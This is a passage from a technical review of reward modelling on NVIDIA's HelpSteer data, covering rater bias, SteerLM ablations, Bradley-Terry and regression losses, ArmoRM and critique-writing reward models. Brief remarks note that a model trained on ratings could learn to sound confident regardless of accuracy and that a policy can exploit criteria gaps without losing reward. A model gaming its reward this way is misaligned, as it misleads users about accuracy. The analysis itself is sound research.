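An overall score might be enough for a developer if raters gave proper weight to every kind of fault. To test whether they do, Hosking and colleagues had a separate group of workers score the same 900 responses from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important. The responses were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

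Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of information in the prompt lowered it much less. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, made no measurable difference, but each appeared in fewer than 1% of responses. The weak effect of factual errors may partly reflect unreliable marking. Agreement between workers, corrected for chance, was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors, and noisy marks make any effect look smaller than it is.

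This seems to conflict with HelpSteer, where helpfulness scores mostly follow correctness scores. However, HelpSteer's correctness score also covers completeness, and the same person rated both correctness and helpfulness. Hosking and colleagues asked only about false statements, and had different people give the overall scores. Their result is the better guide to whether an overall score reflects factual accuracy, at least for untrained raters.

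A separate correctness rating may still be biased by tone. In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that made models answer either confidently or cautiously, then checked a sample of the responses for errors themselves. Even when asked directly about facts, crowdworkers missed many false statements, and they missed more of them in confident responses. By the researchers' count, cautious responses contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, partly because they were shorter, but the workers thought they contained more.

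Confident responses also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality. It is unclear whether confidence raised the scores, since good answers may simply sound more confident. A model trained on either overall ratings or separate attributes could learn to sound confident, and none of HelpSteer's attributes measures tone.

### Removing attributes one at a time

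To test whether each attribute contributes to a finished model, NVIDIA retrained the model without one or more of them, a procedure called ablation. A smaller model, trained on human ratings from HelpSteer and Open Assistant, first predicted nine values for every response in Open Assistant's training set: the five HelpSteer attributes, plus quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. A Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters then learned to write each response from its prompt and these values, using the SteerLM method. The training responses were the same in every variant, so the comparison isolates the effect of the values.

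| Labels used in fine-tuning | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | Reading grade | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 7.54 | 0.561 | 8.7 | 1,193 |
| Without helpfulness | 7.17 | 0.575 | 8.6 | 1,086 |
| Without correctness | 6.92 | 0.547 | 9.0 | 1,175 |
| Without coherence | 7.13 | 0.538 | 8.3 | 1,170 |
| Without complexity | 7.12 | 0.537 | 8.0 | 1,143 |
| Without verbosity | 7.07 | 0.522 | 8.3 | 1,022 |
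| Without any HelpSteer labels | 6.90 | 0.539 | 7.9 | 825 |
| Without any Open Assistant labels | 7.36 | 0.556 | 8.5 | 1,022 |
| No labels | 6.29 | 0.493 | 7.9 | 604 |

The reading grade estimates the year of American schooling needed to follow the text.

The comparison between using all the labels and using none is the most convincing, because a gap of 1.25 points on MT Bench is large. HelpSteer's labels alone raised the score from 6.29 to 7.36, while Open Assistant's alone raised it to 6.90, so HelpSteer's labels appear more useful.

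Wang and colleagues also conclude that all five HelpSteer attributes help, because removing any of them lowers the MT Bench score. This conclusion is much less certain, because MT Bench has only 80 questions. Suppose the gap between two models' scores on the same question has a standard deviation of 2 points, which is plausible on a scale from 1 to 10. The average gap over 80 questions then has a standard error of 2/√80, or about 0.22, so the choice of questions alone could produce gaps of up to about 0.44. The drops from removing helpfulness, coherence and complexity are within that range, the drop for verbosity is just outside it, and only the drop for correctness, 0.62, is clearly beyond it.

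Variation between training runs adds further uncertainty. Wang and colleagues give one result for each variant, and all five comparisons use the same score of 7.54 for the full model. If that run happened to score high, every attribute will look useful. Even if no single label mattered, the full model would have had a one-in-six chance of beating all five variants that each lack one label.

One detail of the table does suggest noise. The model without correctness scored 6.92, and the model without any of the five HelpSteer labels scored 6.90. Removing the other four labels along with correctness therefore lowered the score by only another 0.02, although removing any one of those four from the full set lowered it by about 0.4. Interactions between the labels could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that the full model scored high by chance.

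When NVIDIA removed the helpfulness label, the TruthfulQA score rose from 0.561 to 0.575. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness alone may make a model less truthful. The idea fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that factual errors have little effect on overall scores. But the rise is small for a single training run and 817 questions, and removing correctness lowered the TruthfulQA score less than removing coherence, complexity or verbosity did. If these comparisons reliably showed each label's effect on truthfulness, removing correctness should have lowered the score most.

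Of the five single removals, leaving out complexity lowered the reading grade most, and leaving out verbosity shortened the responses most. This suggests that the policy learned to connect these two style attributes with reading level and length.

Some of the MT Bench gain from labelling may come from requesting long answers. When generating responses, NVIDIA asked for the top value on all five HelpSteer attributes, including verbosity, and the full model's answers were almost twice as long as those of the model without labels. GPT-4 scored the answers, and it may favour longer ones. Length can't explain the whole gain, however, since the model without the correctness attribute wrote almost as much as the full model and scored far lower.

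### One rating against five in a reward model

In a later NVIDIA experiment, Wang and colleagues tested the extra ratings by training two regression reward models on HelpSteer2, one to predict only helpfulness and the other to predict all five attributes. Both started from a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters.

| Learned to predict | RewardBench overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
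|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| All five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that training on one rating avoids conflicts between five objectives and the need to decide how to combine five predictions into one score. The difference of 0.6 points is too small to show that the extra ratings hurt performance, but they also brought no visible overall benefit, despite NVIDIA's earlier argument for predicting verbosity separately. The five-attribute model did lead in Chat-Hard, which tests whether a model can tell a good response from a better one and is the category closest to HelpSteer2's purpose, but only by 1.3 points.

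The two results are compatible because the experiments use the labels differently. RewardBench only tests whether a reward model scores the better response higher. In HelpSteer2, correctness closely tracks helpfulness, while complexity and verbosity barely predict it, so the four ratings besides helpfulness add little information about quality.

In SteerLM, the labels describe responses that the policy is learning to write. Open Assistant contains both short and long answers, and a model trained on them without labels learns a compromise between the two. With verbosity labels, the model can learn to associate length with the label and produce either kind on request. A label is useful for this purpose if it describes the response accurately, even if it doesn't predict quality.

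Separate labels for verbosity and complexity let a developer adjust each one, which a single helpfulness rating would not allow. When NVIDIA varied one label at a time, raising the requested verbosity increased the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters. Complexity was harder to control, and raising it moved the reading grade only from 8.5 to 9.1. The best settings also depend on the training data. NVIDIA requested 4 for both attributes with HelpSteer, but 2 worked better with HelpSteer2, whose responses were longer and more complex.

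### Turning several ratings into one score

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so a developer who predicts several attributes has to combine them. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used fixed weights:

score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Suppose response A has ratings of 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 4 for coherence, while response B has 4, 3 and 4.

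- A scores 0.65 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.45 × 4 = 1.95 + 3.20 + 1.80 = 6.95.
- B scores 0.65 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.45 × 4 = 2.60 + 2.40 + 1.80 = 6.80.

A scores 0.15 higher than B, even though raters found B more helpful. Raters asked to choose directly between the two would probably have picked B, since their choices closely followed the difference in helpfulness.

Such reversals must be uncommon, because helpfulness and correctness usually rise and fall together. If both rise by one standard deviation, the score goes up by about 1.84. The same rise in coherence adds only 0.29, so the formula is mostly a single measure of quality.

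The formula leaves out complexity and verbosity, so it neither rewards nor punishes length directly.

NVIDIA chose the weights because they best separated better responses from worse ones on RewardBench prompts, so a RewardBench score obtained with them is partly a result of tuning on the test.

Fixed weights also treat every prompt alike. Safety should count heavily when a user asks for something dangerous and hardly at all when the user wants help with algebra. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, addressed this with a reward model called ArmoRM. They belong to a university group separate from NVIDIA's. ArmoRM works in four steps:

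1. The group took an existing Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters and trained a small layer on top of it to predict 19 ratings from eight datasets. These include all five HelpSteer attributes, ratings that GPT-4 had produced, and a label for safety. No response had all 19 ratings, so training ignored the missing ones.
2. Most of the predicted ratings rose with verbosity. From each one the group subtracted a multiple of the predicted HelpSteer verbosity rating, chosen so that the correlation with verbosity became zero across a reference dataset.
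3. A second small network reads only the prompt and assigns each attribute a weight. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1.
4. The final score is the weighted sum of the adjusted ratings. The group trained the weighting network on preference pairs, so that chosen responses would score higher than rejected ones.

In symbols, with gᵢ(x) as the weight of attribute i for prompt x, rᵢ as its predicted rating, v as predicted verbosity and λᵢ as the size of the correction:

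R = Σ gᵢ(x) × (rᵢ − λᵢv)

In a simplified case with two attributes, changing the weights can change which response scores higher. Suppose a refusal rates 1.0 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, while a full answer rates 0.1 and 0.9. If the prompt gives safety a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness 0.2, the refusal scores 0.84 and the full answer 0.26. If the weights are 0.1 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, the full answer scores 0.82 and the refusal 0.28.

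The verbosity rating barely predicts quality in HelpSteer2, but it is useful in the second step, where the group subtracts it to correct for length. This correction is crude because it removes the link with length only on average over one dataset, so some link may remain for particular kinds of prompt. It also removes any credit that longer responses earned by containing more of what the user needed.

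ArmoRM scored 89.0 on a RewardBench average that counts some older test sets at half weight, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it was built on. The Chat-Hard score rose from 65.1 to 76.8 and the reasoning score from 86.4 to 97.3, while the ordinary chat score fell slightly. The comparison does not show how much of this came from the separate attributes, because ArmoRM also used a different weighting, a length correction and additional training data. Some of the added preference pairs covered mathematics and code, which could account for much of the rise in reasoning.

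Some evidence suggests that preferences also form differently inside ArmoRM than inside a reward model with a single score. *reward-lens* (2026) measured how far through a model's layers the score gap between two responses reached half its final size. In Skywork, a single-score model, this happened about 90% of the way through for every kind of pair tested. In ArmoRM, it happened earlier on average and varied much more from pair to pair. The paper's explanation is that ArmoRM scores several attributes, but the two models also had different training data.

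Developers can also use ArmoRM's attributes as separate training targets. In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025), researchers mixed pairs of these attributes to create preferences over responses to HelpSteer2 prompts, then trained a small Llama model on those preferences. They evaluated it on five ArmoRM attributes, three of which weren't used in training. Because ArmoRM was used for both training and evaluation, the results can't show whether people would notice an improvement.

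### Written criteria instead of fixed attributes

A fixed attribute such as correctness has to cover every kind of prompt, but it means one thing for a tax question and another for a poem, and the rater has to work out which meaning applies. More recent methods, including NVIDIA's RLBFF, instead reward a response for meeting written criteria or principles, each of which a judge can mark yes or no.

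For the prompt about blue light, the criteria might be that the response has two sentences, mentions the risk to the eyes, and names screens as a source. The good summary meets all three, and the copied sentence meets none. If the reward is the share of criteria met, a developer can see why one response earned more. But someone has to write suitable criteria for each prompt, and a policy can do badly on anything the criteria omit without losing reward.

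The difficulties that Hosking and colleagues found arose with yes-or-no questions, so using that format doesn't remove them. Their workers agreed closely on whether a response refused the request and much less on whether it contained a false statement. Narrower criteria should help most where the broad question was vague, and less where checking the answer takes more knowledge or effort than the judge can give.

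### Controlling attributes inside a model

Developers can also control attributes without any reward or further training. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. In activation steering, a developer calculates the average difference between the activations produced by contrasting prompts, such as requests for brief and for wordy answers. Shifting the activations toward the brief side of that difference while the model writes makes its answers briefer.

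Controlling several attributes at once is harder than controlling one because their directions in the model's activations interfere. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) found in *ORBIT* that the directions for concise and expert writing are partly opposed in one small Llama model, so adding them together partly cancels both. Their method places all the directions in one shared space and rotates the activations towards a combined target. It changes nothing at words where the model already shows the desired attributes.

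They tested it on 500 prompts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, aiming to make responses more helpful, more coherent and less verbose. GPT-4o scored the responses from 0 to 4 using HelpSteer's definitions of each level.

| Method | Helpfulness | Coherence | Verbosity (lower is the aim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.47 | 3.68 | 2.71 |
| MSRS | 3.26 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| MAT-STEER | 3.23 | 3.46 | 2.89 |
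| ORBIT | 3.47 | 3.76 | 2.50 |

ORBIT made responses somewhat more concise and slightly more coherent, with no real change in helpfulness. The two competing methods lowered helpfulness and coherence and did not reduce verbosity. Ghasemi and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, using settings from the earlier work for parts of them, so tuning those methods better might narrow the gap.

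Both competing methods used HelpSteer's human ratings to select training examples. ORBIT used only questions from the dataset and found its directions by contrasting prompts.

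## How should a reward model be trained on these ratings?

A developer can train a reward model to predict the ratings (regression) or to predict which of two responses raters preferred (Bradley-Terry). NVIDIA trained both kinds on largely the same responses, and they were about equally accurate. A model trained first on the ratings and then on the preferences scored highest, but some of its small lead may be due to chance.

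### Predicting the ratings

In an ordinary language model, the last layer turns the activations (the model's internal representation of the text) into a prediction of the next word. To make either kind of reward model, a developer replaces that layer with one that computes a score as a weighted sum of the activations at the end of the response. Training adjusts these weights along with those in the rest of the model.

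A regression reward model for HelpSteer2 has five outputs, one for each attribute, and training reduces the squared error of each:

loss = Σₖ (rₖ(x, y) − aₖ)²

Here x is the prompt, y the response, rₖ the predicted rating for attribute k, and aₖ the rating people gave. If raters gave a response a 4, a prediction of 3 adds 1 to the loss and a prediction of 1 adds 9. When the model can't tell apart several responses with different ratings, it minimizes the loss by predicting the average of those ratings.

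A regression model's scores keep the meaning of the original rating scale, so a predicted helpfulness near 4 marks a very helpful response whatever the prompt was. HelpSteer2-Preference recommends regression models for filtering training data because a developer can keep every response above a fixed threshold.

### Predicting the choice

The Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952, is best known as a way to rank players or teams from the results of their matches. In a reward model, the "players" are responses A and B to the same prompt:

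P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the leader 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training reduces

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

which is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that each response has a true value, that a rater adds a personal bias to each value, and that the rater picks the response with the higher total. The Bradley-Terry formula is then exact if the difference between the rater's two biases follows a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve.

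They also point out that a reward model has far fewer comparisons per response than a sports league has matches per team. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranked 130 language models from over 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in more than 26,000 on average. A response in a preference dataset usually takes part in one. That is too few to estimate a separate score for each response, so the reward model has to learn features of good responses that carry over to responses it hasn't seen.

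The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Suppose a developer adds to every score some number c(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response:

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Adding the same number c(x) to the scores of both responses to a prompt x doesn't change the loss, because the number cancels, so training can't determine c(x). For example, a model might score two answers to a cooking question 2 and 1, and two answers to an algebra question −14 and −15. Adding 20 to both algebra scores would fit the data equally well. The scores therefore compare only responses to the same prompt, and an answer that scores −14 may be excellent. The best model in HelpSteer2-Preference gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response that scored −15 was as likely to be the chosen one as the rejected one.

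This does no harm when a developer wants the best of several responses to one prompt, but it rules out a fixed quality threshold.

### Using the strength of a preference

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. Meta used a variant for Llama 2 that subtracts a margin from the score gap, and NVIDIA introduced one that multiplies the loss instead. With m as the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3:

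- margin loss = −log σ(gap − m)
- scaled loss = −m × log σ(gap)

For a pair in which raters found the chosen response much better (m = 3), the losses are as follows.

| Score gap (chosen minus rejected) | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.127 | 0.020 |

When one response is much better than the other, the margin loss is still high at a gap of 1, even though the model already ranks the two correctly. The margin loss at a gap of 3 equals the regular loss at a gap of 0. To get a low margin loss, the model must therefore score a much better response well over 3 points higher, and a slightly better one well over 1 point higher. The scaled loss sets no such target and has the same effect as showing the model a strong preference three times and a slight one once.

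How strongly a loss pushes the model depends on its slope, meaning how much the loss would fall if the gap widened a little. At a gap of 1, the margin and scaled losses have similar slopes, 0.88 and 0.81, compared with 0.27 for the regular loss. At a gap of −3, where the model scores the worse response much higher, the margin loss's slope is 1.00, barely above the regular loss's 0.95, while the scaled loss's is 2.86. At a gap of 5, the margin loss's slope is about six times the scaled loss's. Serious mistakes therefore drive most of the learning in scaled training, while margin training does more to widen gaps that are already in the right direction.

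Wang and colleagues suggest that the margin loss could push a model away from correct predictions. It could do this only indirectly, if widening the score gap in one pair changes which response scores higher in another. Within a single pair, the loss always pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the other's.

Both variants let strong preferences outweigh slight ones when the data conflict. For example, two pairs might look the same to the model, but raters found the concise response much better in one and the wordy response slightly better in the other. Regular training gives the concise and wordy responses equal scores. Margin training scores the concise response 1.0 higher, and scaled training scores it log 3, or about 1.1, higher. This should make the model more accurate if, as Wang and colleagues expect, raters make more mistakes when they see only a slight difference.

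### The same responses, two kinds of label

Before HelpSteer2-Preference, nobody could fairly compare regression with Bradley-Terry training on public data. Datasets of ratings and datasets of choices between responses differed in their prompts, their responses and how carefully they were collected, and any of these differences could explain why one reward model beat another. Choices derived from ratings were a poor substitute for direct choices, since Wang and colleagues had found that Bradley-Terry models trained on them performed badly. NVIDIA had both ratings and direct choices from the same raters for the same responses.

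After filtering, 6,766 pairs remained for Bradley-Terry training. Every model in the comparison started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

| Training | RewardBench | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Regression, then regular | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| Regression, then margin | 93.0 | 83.8 |
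| Regression, then scaled | 93.7 | 85.7 |
| Regression, then scaled, with extrapolation | 94.1 | 85.7 |
| Raters' written reasons | 88.1 | 82.2 |

Regression and scaled Bradley-Terry differ by only 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the label format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels, including preference strength.

The two methods' training was closely but not exactly matched. The regression model went through HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 pairs of responses twice. The Bradley-Terry models trained on 6,766 pairs, because NVIDIA had removed disputed pairs and near-ties. They went through these pairs only once, because a second pass made them overfit, fitting the training pairs better but new pairs worse. The tie might therefore slightly understate how much a Bradley-Terry model learns from each pair.

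For the combined models, NVIDIA took the trained regression model and continued training it on the raters' direct choices, which raised its score from 93.0 to 93.7. When the team ran the same second stage on choices derived from the helpfulness ratings, the score was 92.9. If the gain is real, it came from new information in the raters' choices, not from changing the loss alone.

The order of training also seems to matter. Training on choices first and ratings second gave 92.2. Wang and colleagues attribute this result to the scale of the scores. A Bradley-Terry model may start the second stage by scoring a response −30 when the correct rating is 3, so the early errors are huge.

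The last improvement, from 93.7 to 94.1, involved no further training. The team used a technique called ExPO, which extends the change in weights from the regression model to the combined model in the same direction.

### Is a one-point lead real?

HelpSteer2-Preference reports no repeated runs, so its results don't show how much a score would vary if NVIDIA trained the same model again.

The choice of test prompts adds uncertainty that a rough calculation can estimate. Suppose two reward models each get 7% of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts wrong and share half of these errors. They then disagree on 7% of the prompts, and the gap between their scores has a standard error of √(0.07/2,985), or about 0.5 points. A gap of up to about one point could therefore be due to chance. The true figure is probably a little higher, because RewardBench weights its four categories equally although they differ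 in size.

For each method, NVIDIA tried three learning rates, which set the size of each training step. It tested up to four saved versions of the model from each run on RewardBench and published the highest score. This inflates every method's score. Extrapolation had a further advantage because NVIDIA also tried ten values for how far to extend the change in weights, then finer steps around the best one. A rise of 0.4 points after so many attempts is weak evidence that extrapolation works.

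After submitting the paper, the team learned that 42 prompts in its training data overlapped with RewardBench prompts, mostly because they used similar templates. It removed them and retrained the combined model, which scored 93.3 instead of 93.7. This is the closest thing to a repeated run. The overlap may have helped slightly, but a change of this size after removing less than half a percent of the prompts suggests that scores ordinarily vary between runs by at least a few tenths of a point.

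Patterns that recur in the table are therefore more trustworthy than any single gap. Scaled training beat regular training by 1.2 points from scratch and by 1.0 after regression. Starting from the regression model raised all three Bradley-Terry variants by 1.0 to 1.5 points, although all three used the same regression model and would have shared any chance advantage it had. Using preference strength and starting from a regression model probably both help. It is less certain that adding Bradley-Terry training improves on regression alone, because only the scaled variant scored higher, by 0.7 points.

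### Would an ordinary classifier do?

Sun and colleagues question whether reward models need the Bradley-Terry formula. Picking the best response only requires scores in the right order, but Bradley-Terry training is also meant to produce accurate probabilities, which is harder. They propose splitting up the pairs, labeling each chosen response "won" and each rejected response "lost", and training an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the prompt and a single response. The classifier's confidence that a response won is the reward.

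Splitting the pairs discards information. A decent response that lost to a superb one gets the same label as a terrible response that lost to a decent one, and the classifier's input doesn't include the other response in the pair. But splitting lets a developer use any standard classification method, including ones that can't process pairs.

The team compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, with five random seeds for each setting. The prompts came from two Anthropic datasets about helpful and harmless answers, and six small language models wrote the responses. An existing reward model stood in for human raters. Its labels usually favored the response with the higher score, but they were wrong more often when the scores were closer. The team varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38% by changing how reliable the labeling was. Each new reward model then picked the best of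 500 responses to a test prompt, and the existing reward model scored the pick.

The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as the labels got worse, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Classifiers also did better overall on HelpSteer prompts, in an experiment described in an appendix.

Violations of the Bradley-Terry assumptions can't explain why those models lost, because the simulated raters made mistakes at exactly the rate that a Bradley-Terry model assumes. However, the reward models in this test were small networks or decision trees that took a fixed numerical summary of each response as input, whereas NVIDIA retrained a whole language model. The simulated data also didn't record how strong each preference was, information that the best of NVIDIA's Bradley-Terry models used. If NVIDIA's filters remove mostly mistaken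 judgements, its data may have few enough wrong labels for Bradley-Terry to be the better choice, but nobody has measured the error rate.

Sun and colleagues also tried comparing responses to different prompts. This would remove the freedom to shift all the scores for a prompt, because the shifts for two different prompts would not cancel. Reward models trained on such comparisons did better, especially when the responses to any one prompt were similar in quality. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so the simulated rater made fewer mistakes. Human raters might not share this advantage, because they would have to decide, for example, whether a sonnet is better than a tax calculation, whereas the simulated rater had a score for every response on a single scale.

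### Learning from ratings and choices at once

NVIDIA trained its combined model on the two kinds of label, ratings and choices, one after the other. ArmoRM's training also used both in turn, but it used choices to train only the layer that weights the ratings, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024).

A third option is to train on both together, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested with a model called SMORM. One shared language model has two output layers. One layer gives a single score and learns from choices, and the other predicts the attribute ratings. The training loss is the sum of the two losses described above:

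loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) + Σₖ (rₖ(x, y) − aₖ)²

The rated responses don't have to be the same as the compared ones, so a developer can combine a small set of ratings with a large set of comparisons. Both losses train the shared model. Zhang and colleagues expect the ratings to teach it to represent several kinds of quality, and the more plentiful comparisons to correct how it ranks responses.

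They combined 40,000 general preference pairs with HelpSteer2's ratings and compared SMORM with models trained on only one of the two.

| Language model | Source of the score | Test | One dataset | Both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Choices | RewardBench | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Ratings | RewardBench | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Ratings | RewardBench | 66.0 | 79.9 |
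| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Ratings | RM-Bench | 52.0 | 64.4 |

These gains are far too large to be noise, but they may not come from the combined loss. SMORM was trained on two datasets and the models it was compared with on one each, so it also had more training text. The models trained only on ratings were also weak baselines, because Zhang and colleagues scored responses by a plain average of the ratings, which rewards verbosity as much as correctness. For its own five-attribute model in HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA searched for the best weight for each attribute and allowed negative weights.

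Another SMORM experiment controls for the extra text. It used about 80,000 preference pairs and only those HelpSteer2 responses that already appeared in them, so the ratings added labels but no new responses. A small policy then generated up to 405 responses to a prompt, the reward model being tested picked one, and a separate, larger reward model scored the pick. SMORM's picks scored higher than those of a plain Bradley-Terry model. They also scored higher than picks made by averaging the scores of two separately trained models, which did worse than Bradley-Terry alone. This is better evidence that training on both kinds of label helps, though no people judged the picks.

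Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that a high score from the choice layer guarantees a good average rating. The inequality is average rating ≥ c × score − ε, for some constants c and ε. The theorem assumes that the numbers representing a response stay within fixed limits. Under that assumption, some ε satisfies the inequality for any two scoring layers, even unrelated ones, so the guarantee is useful only if ε is small. The theorem doesn't show that ε is small, so the case for joint training depends on the experiments.

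A 7-billion-parameter model trained with SMORM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 88.8 for a 70-billion-parameter model. Matching a model ten times its size is a good result, but the difference is too small to support the claim that the smaller model outperformed the larger one. The smaller model also had 40,000 additional preference pairs.

### Reward models that write before they score

NVIDIA also trained a model on the reasons that HelpSteer2's raters had written for their choices. The model was given the prompt and both responses, and learned to write a rater's explanation followed by a verdict. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 84.0 for the same Llama model without this training, but was about five points below regression.

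The explanations seem to have been the problem. When NVIDIA left them out and trained the model to answer only "Response 1" or "Response 2", the score rose to 90.0. The raters had written their explanations with little guidance, and about half of their opening verdicts did not include a "because". People may also decide first and find a reason afterwards. If so, a model that imitates the reason learns little about how to reach the decision.

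For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used a different method, based on earlier work by DeepSeek. The reward model still writes a critique before giving a score, but it learns through reinforcement learning which critiques lead to the right scores instead of copying human explanations. The team compared these models with scaled Bradley-Terry models trained on the same data. In the columns marked "32 critiques", each response's score is the average from 32 critiques written by the model.

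| Training data | Test | Bradley-Terry | One critique | 32 critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of HelpSteer3-Preference | RM-Bench | 78.5 | 82.7 | 84.0 |
| All of HelpSteer3-Preference | JudgeBench | 68.9 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| English part only | RM-Bench | 79.9 | 82.8 | 84.1 |
| English part only | JudgeBench | 73.7 | 73.4 | 77.1 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | RM-Bench | 77.3 | 81.7 | 83.4 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | JudgeBench | 68.6 | 72.0 | 75.7 |

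Wang and colleagues summarise the gain by comparing the best model of each kind on each test. On RM-Bench, the best score rises from 82.4 to 84.2 with one critique and 85.5 with 32. On JudgeBench, it rises from 73.7 to 75.1 with one and 78.6 with 32. No single model scored best on both tests. The JudgeBench percentages are consistent with a test of 350 pairs, so the rise from 73.7 to 75.1 amounts to five pairs, and the English models' scores of 73.7 and 73.4 differ by one pair. The gains from 32 critiques are more convincing than those from one.

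Most of the improvement is in mathematics and code. With training on all of HelpSteer3-Preference, one critique raised the RM-Bench score from 82.7 to 91.4 in mathematics and from 66.1 to 75.0 in code. Chat hardly changed (73.6 and 73.7), and safety fell slightly. A model that writes a critique can work through a calculation before judging it, but this helps little in predicting which of two conversational answers people would prefer.

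The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing critiques, because the two kinds of reward model started from different language models. The Bradley-Terry models started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The team tried this model for the critique writers too, but it didn't work, so they switched to a 49-billion-parameter NVIDIA model that had already been trained to reason step by step. That earlier training may account for much of the critique writers' advantage in mathematics and code.

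Scoring a response with a critique takes more than a hundred times as much computation as scoring it with a conventional reward model, because a critique can run to hundreds of tokens, while a conventional score takes about as much computation as generating one token. Writing 32 critiques per response raises the ratio to more than 3,000. Wang and colleagues consider this impractical for reinforcement learning, which requires a score for every response the policy writes, and recommend critique writers for small evaluations. However, the hundredfold figure covers only the scoring. The policy also generates hundreds of tokens for each response, so one critique per response would increase the total computation for training by much less than a hundredfold.

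NVIDIA has continued to develop reward models that write critiques, despite the extra computation they require. It lists one named Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM-2603 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. GenRM is NVIDIA's abbreviation for generative reward model, and the final digits probably stand for March 2026. The name also indicates that the model has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token, so long critiques take less computation than its total size suggests.

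## Which method of training the final model does best on these data?

NVIDIA compared training methods on its own data in three papers. SteerLM did best in the HelpSteer paper, no method clearly did best in HelpSteer2, and REINFORCE did best by a wide margin in HelpSteer2-Preference. The starting model and the preference data changed from one paper to the next, so the three results can't be used to rank the methods. The evidence is strongest for REINFORCE, because its lead was by far the largest and closely related methods have done well elsewhere. But its reward model learned only from helpfulness ratings and choices between responses, not from the other four attributes.

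### How SteerLM works

DPO, PPO and REINFORCE need a single verdict on each response, so a developer who has five ratings must pick one or merge them. SteerLM keeps them separate. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, proposed it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. In its basic form it has four steps:

1. Train an attribute predictor, a model that reads a prompt and a response and predicts the ratings people would give.
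2. Use the predictor to label every response in a fine-tuning set.
3. Fine-tune the policy on that set, with the labels added to each prompt, so that it learns which kind of response goes with which values.
4. When someone uses the model, put the desired values in the prompt, usually the highest ones for quality.

The third step uses the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning. The only change is that the model sees the labels a as well as the prompt x when it predicts each token of the response y:

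loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | a, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

SteerLM makes use of poor responses, which do harm in ordinary fine-tuning. For example, ordinary fine-tuning on the response about blue light that only copied the first sentence would teach the policy to copy. SteerLM teaches the policy that copying goes with a helpfulness of 0, and the user then asks for a helpfulness of 4.

Dong and colleagues used predicted labels, even for responses that people had already rated, for two reasons. The predictor can label data that nobody has rated, such as the 348,600 conversations they took from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of choices between responses. It also evens out differences between raters, some of whom give full marks more readily than others. However, any consistent mistake by the predictor, such as overrating confident answers, ends up in all the labels.

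The original method had a further round of training. The policy was prompted for top-quality responses, the predictor rated those responses, and the policy was then trained on them with those ratings. NVIDIA dropped this round for HelpSteer because it had added little. It also replaced the original predictor, a language model that generated the ratings as text, with a regression model that worked better.

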